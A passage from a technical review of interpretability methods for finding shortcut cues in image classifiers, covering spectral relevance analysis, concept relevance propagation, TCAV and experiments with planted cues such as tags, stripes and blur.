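The fourth step works as follows. Let w_ij be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not, and let W be the matrix of these values. Let D be a matrix with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is L = D − W. For any list of numbers x, with one number per heatmap,

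xᵀLx = Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the graph is in one piece, every heatmap must then have the same number. If it falls into two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, which gives two independent solutions. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of separate pieces.

Suppose there are four heatmaps, with a link between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two clusters. Real heatmaps seldom separate so cleanly. If a weak link with weight 0.1 joins heatmaps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters. When groups overlap heavily, the eigenvalues rise smoothly and the number of clusters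 is unclear.

The eigenvectors show which cluster each image's heatmap belongs to. In the example, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), so its signs separate the first two heatmaps from the last two. With more clusters, a standard clustering algorithm groups the heatmaps using several eigenvectors at once.

Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale the Laplacian to compare eigenvalues between classes of different sizes. A class with unusually large gaps between eigenvalues is a good one to inspect first. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, similarly rank classes by how well their clusters separate. A dataset like ImageNet needs such a ranking because a person would otherwise have to go through the clusters of 1,000 classes.

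A cluster is a set of images on which the classifier's relevance has a similar layout. It may reflect a shortcut cue or a core feature seen from a particular angle, and the eigenvalues do not distinguish between the two. In the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed, one cluster centred on the horse and rider, another on the hurdles in show-jumping pictures, and others on a photographer's tag.

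### Choices and blind spots in the clustering

The method requires more human work than the list of steps suggests. Delzer and Bender tried four standard clustering algorithms, but the clusters almost never matched the cue they were looking for. They got much better results by plotting the images in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and drawing the boundaries by hand, though they already knew which cue to look for. One of their two plotting methods tended to split the largest group into several, which could easily mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

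Delzer and Bender also found that a heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to its usefulness for clustering. On photographs of faces, heatmaps that made sense to a person did not always produce good clusters, and on simple artificial images, heatmaps that looked worse often produced good ones. They think good clustering depends on relevance patterns being consistent within a group and different between groups.

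Rare cues are also a problem, because each image in the graph links to k others. In a class with 1,000 images, k is about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If only five of those images contain a cue, each can link to at most four others with the cue, so at least three of its seven links must go to images without it. The five images therefore can't form a separate piece of the graph, however distinctive their heatmaps are. A larger k makes the graph less sensitive to noise, but it also raises the number of images that must share a cue before they can form a separate piece.

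### Why pixel heatmaps favour cues that stay in one place

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so the same cue in different places counts as different patterns.

For example, suppose that each heatmap has a total relevance of 1. In image 1, all of it is on a tag in the lower left cell. In image 2, all of it is on an identical tag in the upper right cell. Image 3 has no tag, and its relevance is spread evenly over a horse that covers 100 cells in the middle, with 0.01 in each. The distance between the two tag heatmaps is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and the distance between either of them and the horse heatmap is √(1² + 100 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.00. So each tag heatmap is closer to the horse heatmap than to the other tag heatmap, although the classifier uses the same cue in both tag images.

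Shrinking the heatmaps helps only with small shifts in position. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 20 × 20 grid is about 11 pixels wide, so a tag that moves from one corner to another lands in a different cell.

SpRAy on pixels is therefore best at finding cues that recur at the same place in the frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two such shortcut cues this way, the photographer's tag near the bottom of the picture and padding along the image border. Even the tag formed two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, though a person can easily see that they belong together. A plaster that may lie on any side of a mole would be harder to find, because its images could scatter over many small groups or disappear into the main one.

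Another difficulty is that a heatmap may not distinguish a cue that spreads over the whole image from a valid feature. If a scanner gives all its X-rays a slight tint, the relevance of the tint may fall on the lungs, where the relevance of the disease also falls, so heatmaps of the two could look much the same.

### Clustering relevance in a hidden layer

LRP computes the relevance of every unit in the network on its way back to the pixels, so SpRAy can cluster the relevance scores of a hidden layer instead of the pixel scores, as Anders and colleagues do.

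In a convolutional layer, summing or averaging a channel's relevance over all positions gives one number per channel and discards the location. Suppose one channel responds to printed letters and another to fur. If all the relevance in both tag images from the example above passes through the letter channel, both have the scores (1, 0), and the distance between them drops from 1.41 to 0. The horse image has the scores (0, 1) and is now far from both. If the researcher keeps the scores for each position, some of the dependence on location remains.

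Hidden layers also help separate cues that overlap in the image. Delzer and Bender give the example of a background texture and a colour cast, which cover the same pixels. A heatmap adds their relevance together. If different channels respond to texture and colour, their relevance stays separate in the hidden layer, and images can form groups by which cue matters more.

The user must also choose which layer to analyse. Anders and colleagues found that simple artefacts separated best at the input, while a more complex one separated better deeper in the network. Delzer and Bender report that the choice of layer affected their results more than any other setting. For background brightness, a simple cue, a middle layer worked better than the one before the output, but the last layers were best for most of their other cues. They found suitable layers by trial and error. TCAV has the same weakness,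 as the conflicting results for rulers in the skin-lesion network showed, but its users know which concept the layer has to encode. SpRAy users have to choose a layer before they know which cue it should encode.

### How concept relevance propagation works

Hidden-layer clustering can group images because the same channels matter for all of them, but a person can't tell from a list of channel numbers what those channels represent. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* by following the relevance of one unit at a time.

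1. Choose an image and a class, and run LRP backwards from the class score to a chosen layer.
2. Add up the relevance of each unit over all positions, and rank the units.
3. Keep the relevance of one unit and set that of all others in the layer to zero.
4. Continue backwards to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that unit alone.
5. Repeat for the other high-ranking units, and collect example images for each.

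The result is the conditional relevance R(x|θ), where x is the image and θ is the set of conditions, such as "class: dog; unit: 274". At the restricted layer, the propagation rule has one extra factor:

R_i←j(x|θ) = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) m_j R_j(x|θ)

Here m_j is 1 if θ includes unit j and 0 otherwise.

In the two-pixel example, keeping only unit A gives a heatmap of (2, 2), and keeping only unit B gives (4, 2). These add up to the full heatmap of (6, 4). In general, the single-unit heatmaps add up to the full one because the rule splits each unit's relevance separately. CRP shows how much each unit contributes to each pixel, where the full heatmap shows only the sum, but it adds no new information about the score as a whole.

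A researcher can set conditions in several layers at once to trace how the network builds up a feature. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues looked at a channel that seemed to respond to animals on branches. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they traced the channel's relevance back to channels for wood and bright feathers. This could help in an audit, since a channel that appears to detect an animal may get much of its relevance from the branch.

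### Most relevant images instead of most active ones

A unit's heatmap shows where the unit matters in one image. A person needs more examples to work out what the unit stands for. Researchers usually look at the images that activate the unit most, but a unit can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the class score. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use relevance maximisation, which selects the images in which the unit has the highest relevance for a chosen class. They show only the relevant part of each image.

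Under the basic LRP rule, the relevance of a unit in the layer just before the output is its activation times its weight for the class being explained. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on a picture of a puma and 4 on a picture of a safe, and its weights for these classes are 0.1 and 1. Its relevance for the correct class is then 1 on the puma picture and 4 on the safe picture, so the safe picture ranks first by relevance even though the puma picture ranks first by activation.

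For a single class in that last layer, though, the weight is the same for every image, so if it is positive, ranking images by relevance gives the same order as ranking them by activation. The two methods can differ there only when a researcher compares classes. In earlier layers they can also differ within a class, because a unit's effect depends on how the later layers process its activation.

The difference was visible in a group of channels that responded to a watermark in ImageNet photographs of safes. Achtibat and colleagues concluded from the top-activating images that these channels detected white strokes. The most relevant images showed that the network used the channels to detect strokes in written characters, which is much closer to the actual shortcut, the watermark.

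Another case shows that channels with similar activations can have opposite effects. Several channels in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the class "remote control", while one for the layout of a keyboard had negative relevance. For laptops, the pattern was nearly reversed. Someone who saw only the top-activating images might have treated the channels as duplicates.

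### Identical heatmaps with different causes

An ordinary heatmap cannot show whether the network used a region's colour or its shape, which matters when only one of them is a core feature. If a camera gave many photographs of a bird species a reddish tint, the colour of the head could be a shortcut cue, but the shape of the bill would not be.

Suppose a layer has a colour unit and a shape unit, and two pictures of this bird both get a class score of 10. The relevance is distributed like this:

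| Image | Relevance through | Head | Body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour unit | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | Shape unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Both (ordinary heatmap) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | Colour unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Shape unit | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Both (ordinary heatmap) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The two images have identical ordinary heatmaps, so SpRAy on pixels gives a distance of zero between them. With CRP, a person can see that colour accounts for 80% of the score in image 1 and 20% in image 2. SpRAy on hidden-layer relevance would also separate the images, since it compares (8, 2) with (2, 8), but someone would still have to find out that the first unit responds to colour.

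Achtibat and colleagues describe a real case of this kind involving a picture of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body. CRP found separate channels for red spots, black eyes and dots, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction.

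### From a group of images to a named cue

SpRAy is better suited to proposing candidates, and CRP to identifying them. SpRAy needs only images, their classes and a classifier, and it returns groups of images that deserve a closer look. CRP needs a starting point, because a layer with 512 channels in a 1,000-class classifier has 512,000 combinations of channel and class, far too many for anyone to check. Achtibat and colleagues reduce the number by starting from one image and examining only the channels most relevant to it. For the safe, they began with a heatmap that already highlighted the band across the picture where the watermark was. If a cue occurs in 1% of a class's images, a randomly chosen starting image probably won't contain it.

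The two methods therefore work well together. An auditor can use SpRAy to find an unusual group of images, use CRP to see which channels a few of them share, and then look at the most relevant images for those channels. The last step can also reveal other classes for which the same channels are relevant. After using images of safes to identify a watermark channel, Achtibat and colleagues searched for other classes in which it was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, among others.

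A person still has to name what the images share and decide whether that feature belongs to the class. Achtibat and colleagues describe names like "red spot" and "black eyes" as their own subjective reading. Neither method needs a concept list, as network dissection does, but the example images come from a dataset, so they won't show a cue that is absent from it.

High relevance also doesn't show that the prediction depends on the cue. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark on the safe, one after another. The network lost some support for its prediction, but they concluded that the watermark was not decisive, because other features were enough to recognise the safe. LRP divides up the score the network gave, and doesn't calculate what the network would have predicted without the watermark.

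### When one unit holds several features

CRP treats each channel as if it stood for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a concept can also involve a set of channels.

The watermark channel breaks the assumption because it also helps the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, which are core features. Choosing example images separately for each class makes these different uses visible, as the examples for "safe" show watermarks and those for "puma" show whiskers. Top-activating images would mix all the classes together. Because the channel also detects core features, removing it to get rid of the watermark could harm the recognition of pumas and webs.

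Choosing images by class does not help when one channel responds to two things within the same class. Suppose a channel for dog fur also responds to plasters. Fur gives it a relevance of 5 in most dog pictures, and a plaster gives it a relevance of 1 in a few where little fur is visible. The most relevant images will all show fur, and so will the top-activating ones. A heatmap of the channel for one of the plaster pictures would reveal the cue by highlighting the plaster, but the auditor would have to come across that picture by chance.

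The opposite problem occurs when a cue involves many channels. If a watermark accounts for 4 points of a class score of 10, spread evenly over 20 channels, each has a relevance of 0.2. A fur channel with a relevance of 1 ranks above each of them, although the watermark matters four times as much. CRP can compute a heatmap for a set of channels by including them all in θ, but someone has to know which channels belong together. Achtibat and colleagues group channels by the similarity of their activations. This is risky because channels with similar activations can have relevance of opposite signs, as in their own example with the buttons.

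Mixed units can also make a harmless feature look relevant. Suppose a layer has two units, both with a weight of 1 for the class, and a picture without a plaster gives them activations of (2, 2). Adding a plaster changes the activations to (3, 1). The class score is 4 either way, so the plaster has no effect on it. But the relevance of the first unit rises from 2 to 3, and an auditor who associates that unit with plasters might conclude that plasters support the class. The auditor would have to look at both units to see that the relevance of the second falls by the same amount and cancels the rise.

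This weakness comes from assigning relevance to single units, which the propagation rule doesn't require. The relevance of a layer can be divided among any components that add up to its activation. These can be the latents of a sparse autoencoder, provided that the offset and the reconstruction error are also assigned relevance. An auditor could then compute a heatmap and a set of most relevant images for each latent. The method would depend on each latent, instead of each channel, representing one concept.

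## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers plant a shortcut cue themselves so that they know what a detection method should find before they try it. When a method finds no cue in an ordinary network, they can't tell whether the network has none or the method missed one, because nobody has a complete list of the cues the network relies on.

Most of these experiments follow a similar plan:

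1. Add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, and train a network on them.
2. Train another network that does not rely on the cue.
3. Confirm the difference with an intervention, such as adding the cue to new images and counting how many predictions change.
4. Produce explanations of both networks, and check whether they reveal which network relies on the cue.

The experiments differ mainly in how they do the check in step 4. Some use a formula that compares two heatmaps, some use a trained classifier, and some use human judges. The human judges' results depend heavily on whether they know which cue to look for.

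### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues used a planted cue to check their method, TCAV. TCAV measures whether a small step towards a named concept raises a class score. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, a captioned picture of a cab always had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption about 30% of the time. At 100% noise, the captions were useless for the task.

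Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to estimate what it had learned to use. They concluded that it used the picture if its accuracy stayed high and the caption if its accuracy dropped. They then computed one CAV from the pictures of a class and another from its captions, with all the other pixels shuffled.

The TCAV scores matched the estimates. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and TCAV gave the picture a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose with the amount of noise.

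These estimates are rough, however. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify the images from the picture alone, but it may still use a caption when there is one. For example, it might classify a cab correctly without a caption but label it a cucumber when the caption reads "cucumber". Testing the network on pictures with wrong captions would have checked this directly. The experiment also tested TCAV on only two concepts, both of which the researchers knew to be relevant.

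In the same study, 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, tried to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. Each person assessed one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. For each class and each of two kinds of heatmap, they looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption each were.

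People using the heatmaps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of heatmap led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The result for cabs at 100% noise is especially damaging because it hardly depends on the rough estimates. The network had nothing to learn from the captions, but people who looked at its heatmaps saw no clear difference in importance between caption and picture. However, no participants saw TCAV scores, so the study is not evidence that people do better with TCAV.

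### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested more methods on a wider range of cues. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. The cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background. In the hand X-rays, the cue appeared in images from the pre-puberty class.

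Adebayo and colleagues used the intervention described earlier to confirm that a network relied on a cue. They added the cue to images that the network assigns to other classes. The share of these images that moves to the cue's class is the network's "spurious score". For example, if the tag moves 180 of 200 untagged X-rays to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

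They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. They used it in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes the spurious network's heatmap for an image with the cue, and compares it with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
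- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the spurious and the normal network for an image without the cue. If the value is high, someone who inspects only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- The false-alarm measure compares the heatmaps of the two networks for an image with the cue. If the value is high, the normal network looks as if it relies on the cue too.

All four heatmap methods in the test use gradients, and none is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. For the tag on X-rays of hands, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the known-signal measure, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag. For the blur, they scored between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three tasks, although the networks' predictions depended as heavily on the blur as on the tag.

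The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal network's heatmaps with the same ideal heatmap, so a high score here is a mistake. For dogs, the simplest method, which shows each pixel's plain gradient, scored 0.76 with the normal network and 0.71 with the spurious one. A user could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the network relied on it. For hand X-rays, the spurious network scored higher, as it should, but the difference was still small (0.65 versus 0.56).

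The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal a tag or stripe to a user who doesn't know about it. But for the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale. So the two networks' heatmaps differed even on ordinary images. The planted cue might have caused this difference, or any two separately trained networks might differ as much. Comparing two normal networks would help settle this.

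The measure also relies on a strict sense of "unknown", in which the user never looks at an image with the cue. Someone checking the pre-puberty class with its own training images would see the tag all the time, and might notice it in the heatmaps without having suspected it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a whole class, uses such images.

### TCAV with and without the right concept

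For hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with the planted cues and six ordinary concepts, which were joints and bones that a radiologist checks to judge a child's age. A radiologist marked these joints and bones in 325 images per concept. The researchers trained each CAV 100 times and compared the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

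TCAV detected that the network relied on the tag or the stripes when they were among the tested concepts. It failed to detect reliance on the blur even when the blur was tested. One might have expected TCAV to handle blur better than a heatmap does, because TCAV doesn't need to locate a cue in the image.

TCAV did not reveal the planted cue when the cue was left out of the tested concepts. The scores of the six ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between the spurious network and the normal one. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding, since a statistical test can miss a real difference, but it fits how TCAV works. A score for the wrist measures sensitivity to the wrist, and there is no particular reason for it to change when a network also learns to use a tag.

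TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did. It correctly scored the planted cues as unimportant to normal networks, so a positive TCAV result for a visible cue was more trustworthy here than a highlighted region in a heatmap. However, the planted cues had no natural link to anything else in the images. TCAV can also raise false alarms when concepts occur together, as red and triangles did in the artificial shapes described earlier.

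ACE generates concepts automatically, so users don't have to name them. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and tests each group with TCAV. A cue can become its own concept only if the segmentation step isolates it. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether this step would isolate the planted cues. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

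They also tested a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Users sometimes count how many of the top-ranked images belong to the correct class, and take a high share as a good sign. The share was higher for spurious networks, so this check would have increased confidence in them.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Formulas can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

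| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the cue.

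The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious network a median rating of 4, while those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave it a 3. The median for the normal network stayed at 4 with the same explanations, so they did cause some doubt about the spurious network in particular. The influential training images lowered both medians to 3, which suggests general caution. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who feels neutral about a classifier may well approve it for use. The ratings also measure doubt about the network, and a person can doubt a network without knowing what is wrong with it.

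### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. They show this with made-up heatmaps for simple pictures of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe. Perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. Nobody could tell from these scores alone that the noise was worthless.

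Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the network it came from is spurious. The classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks is the explainer divergence score. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means the explanations did little to help the classifier identify spurious networks.

The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from spurious networks, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach is

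minimum loss = 1 − D

in bits, where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. If both kinds of network produce the same explanations equally often, D is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If they never produce the same explanation, D is 1 and the loss can be 0. A trained classifier's loss would therefore estimate how much an explanation reveals, but real classifiers seldom got close enough to the minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

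The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, 100 spurious and 100 normal networks were trained. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on explanations of the other 30.

Every kind of explanation scored above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify spurious networks from heatmaps almost perfectly, with scores from 0.987 to 1.00. On dSprites, heatmaps scored between 0.717 and 0.831, and influential training images did somewhat better. Concept-based explanations usually scored lowest, with values from 0.569 to 0.744 over both collections. (These explanations came from a method that predicts concept labels from a network's activations, so they show what the network encodes. TCAV also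 involves the class score, and might have done better or worse.)

Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of a problem in these heatmaps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts, in a form that people can't perceive.

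This is compatible with the results from Adebayo and colleagues, who found that people and simple similarity measures fail to extract the information. It is less clear that the cue in the new experiment was "unknown", because the classifier learned from 140 networks with known labels, half of which relied on that same cue. An auditor usually has only one network. To build a similar collection, the auditor would have to choose a cue to plant, and anyone who has already thought of the cue can test for it by adding it to some images and counting the changed predictions. A more relevant test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and check whether it recognises networks that rely on stripes.

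The near-perfect scores may also arise partly because the classifier detects a difference in training data. In the outline of the method, the spurious networks are trained on images with the planted cue and the normal networks on clean images. This difference could affect a network in ways that have little to do with reliance on the cue. A third group of networks could test this explanation if their training images had the cue equally often in every class, so that the cue was present but didn't help with classification.

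### A border that participants knew about

Achtibat and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) and tested it on people in the same study. CRP gives each important channel its own heatmap and a set of example images. They trained two networks on ImageNet photographs, and one network learned to use a thick black border around the image. Mechanical Turk participants saw explanations for images with the border and answered yes or no to whether the border had influenced the prediction. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different explanation method.

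With CRP, people answered correctly 89.1% of the time when the network used the border and 72.6% of the time when it did not. The next best method was Grad-CAM, a coarse kind of heatmap, with 74.9% and 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method that Kim and colleagues also gave their participants, people scored 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing. CRP's advantage over every other method was statistically significant.

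This is good evidence that example images help people interpret a heatmap. A heatmap of a bordered image might highlight the edges for several reasons, but the reason is easier to see if the most relevant images for a channel all have black borders. False alarms were still common. People using CRP wrongly blamed the border for 27.4% of the harmless predictions, and people using Grad-CAM did so for 47.4%.

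People's ratings of confidence and clarity again predicted their performance poorly. The group with Integrated Gradients was the most confident, at about 77%, and did worst. People also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them much more to look at.

The participants knew that the border was the cue in question, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The study therefore corresponds to the dog experiment's condition with a warning. CRP's main attraction is that it can reveal a feature nobody has named. Testing this would require a study in which people see the explanations without first hearing about the border.

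### Sorting images by an unequal cue

Many methods for repairing a network need labels showing which training images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels when few images break the link between cue and class.

They used five sets of images, each with two classes:

- Squares: small red squares, dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
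- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, smiling or not. The cue is how opaque a watermark in the corner is.
- Blond: photographs of celebrities, blond or not. The cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without breast cancer. The cue is a difference in colour between two hospitals.
- Follicles: ovarian follicles at an early or a later stage. The cue is their size.

Only the background brightness and the watermark are strictly planted shortcuts. For hair colour and tissue, Delzer and Bender selected images so that an existing attribute correlated with the class, and they did not alter the follicles.

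Apart from Follicles, each set has 1,000 images and comes in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue appears in 10 of the 500 images in one class and 490 of the 500 in the other. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half the images in one class and 10 in the other. The networks were tested on images in which cue and class were less strongly linked, to confirm that they relied on the cues. On the symmetric Squares, for example, accuracy fell to 1.8% in the group where the cue was most misleading.

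SpRAy sorted each class into images with and without the cue, which gives four groups per set. The table shows what share of the images in a group had the correct label, for the worst and the best group:

| Images and cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 81.8% to 100% | 98.4% to 100% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | 20.0% to 99.4% | no usable labels |
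| Blond, gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17, hospital colour | labels for one class only | 64.5% to 99.8% |
| Follicles, size | 63.4% to 96.5% (original proportions) | – |

The high values mostly belong to the large groups, where correct labels are easy to get. In the symmetric Smiling set, 10 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in that group, and only 6 belonged there. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 set, the hospitals were equally common among the healthy samples, so guessing would be right half the time. SpRAy's labels for these samples were 64.5% and 71.3% correct.

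The failure with watermarks is surprising, because the photographer's tag on horse pictures was the best-known success of the original SpRAy study. Delzer and Bender point out that their watermark was in every picture and varied continuously from transparent to opaque, while the horse tag was either there or not. A picture whose watermark was 49% opaque counted as having no cue and one at 51% counted as having it, though a network would hardly treat them differently. Follicle size has the same problem, because many follicles are close to the line between small and large.

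The small groups made clustering harder. Ten images can form a separate cluster under SpRAy's original linking rule, but ten faces with different poses, backgrounds and lighting may not produce heatmaps similar enough to be grouped together. Ten were enough for the plain images of squares, where little else varies.

The failure with gender may be less informative about SpRAy, because the networks relied on gender less heavily than on most of the other cues. Average accuracy across groups in the symmetric version was 72.7% for gender, compared with 51.1% for Squares. People also infer gender from many details, such as hair, make-up and a beard, so images that share this cue need not share a pattern of relevance.

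In two cases, SpRAy found a different cue from the intended one. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version these all happened to be in the same class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar and missed the difference in colour. In the Blond set, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both cases as failures because they needed labels for the intended cue. For someone looking for unknown shortcuts, the bar would be a good candidate, though nobody tested whether changing it changes the predictions.

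These results are also better than an ordinary user could expect. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue would have arrived at the same clusters.

### No blinded test of sparse autoencoders

To test sparse autoencoders in the same way, researchers would plant a cue, train a dictionary on the network's activations, and give the latents to people who don't know what the cue is. A search of preprints found no such experiment. So the central claim for these dictionaries, that they help people find cues nobody thought to name, lacks the kind of test that TCAV and heatmaps have had since 2022.

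The closest case involves text rather than images. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found this suspicious and discovered that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Nobody had planted this cue, so the latent led to a real discovery.

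However, a simpler method might have led to the same result. The researchers took an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same activations, without a sparse autoencoder, and ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation. The researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test, so it is unclear whether someone using only the linear classifier would have noticed the pattern.

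A test on images should include blur as a planted shortcut. Heatmaps and TCAV both failed on blur, but a sparse autoencoder might do better because a latent can represent a property of the whole image. If a latent represented blur, its top-activating images would all be blurred. The test should also include a rare cue, because the autoencoder's dictionary may have no latent for it. If participants had only a common cue to find, the results would overstate how well the dictionary works.

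### Strong cues that the tester chose

A method that fails on a planted shortcut will probably fail on subtler ones too. Success is weaker evidence of how a method will do on other shortcuts, because the planted cues are so strong. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that changed their prediction for more than 85% of images when the cue was added, and compared them with networks that did so for less than 10%. Many real shortcuts probably have an effect between these two levels, like the watermark on the safe, which supported the prediction but was not decisive.

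The range of cues is narrow too. Testers plant cues that they can think of and that a program can easily add to an image, so they mostly use tags, stripes, borders and squares. These are also the cues that a heatmap can point to. Testers can't paste gender or age onto an image in the same way. They can select images by gender, as Delzer and Bender did, but this can introduce other differences, such as the background colours that SpRAy picked up.

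The comparison networks are known to be free only of the planted cues. A dog classifier that ignores tags, stripes and blur may still recognise some breeds by the grass or the sofa behind them. If a participant in the dog study noticed this and gave the "normal" network a low rating, that correct judgement would have counted as a mistake.

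## Audits of existing networks with concept scores and relevance clusters

Researchers have also applied these methods to networks in which nobody had planted a cue. These audits have no known correct answer to compare against, so a watermark highlighted in a heatmap is only a candidate until someone alters it and checks the prediction. If the researchers already suspected the cue, confirming it is useful to whoever runs the network, but it is weak evidence that the method can find cues nobody has thought of.

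### A horse tag and bands of blue sky

Lapuschkin and colleagues used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to audit two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to it. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision (a score that is higher when horse pictures are ranked above all others) of 80.5% and 81.6%.

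Only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the photographer's tag, which appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's output. The researchers edited only a few pictures, but across the full test set, the Fisher vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one, while the deep network did about equally well on both.

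SpRAy did not discover the tag, though. Manual inspection of heatmaps had already revealed it, so in this case SpRAy recovered a known cue.

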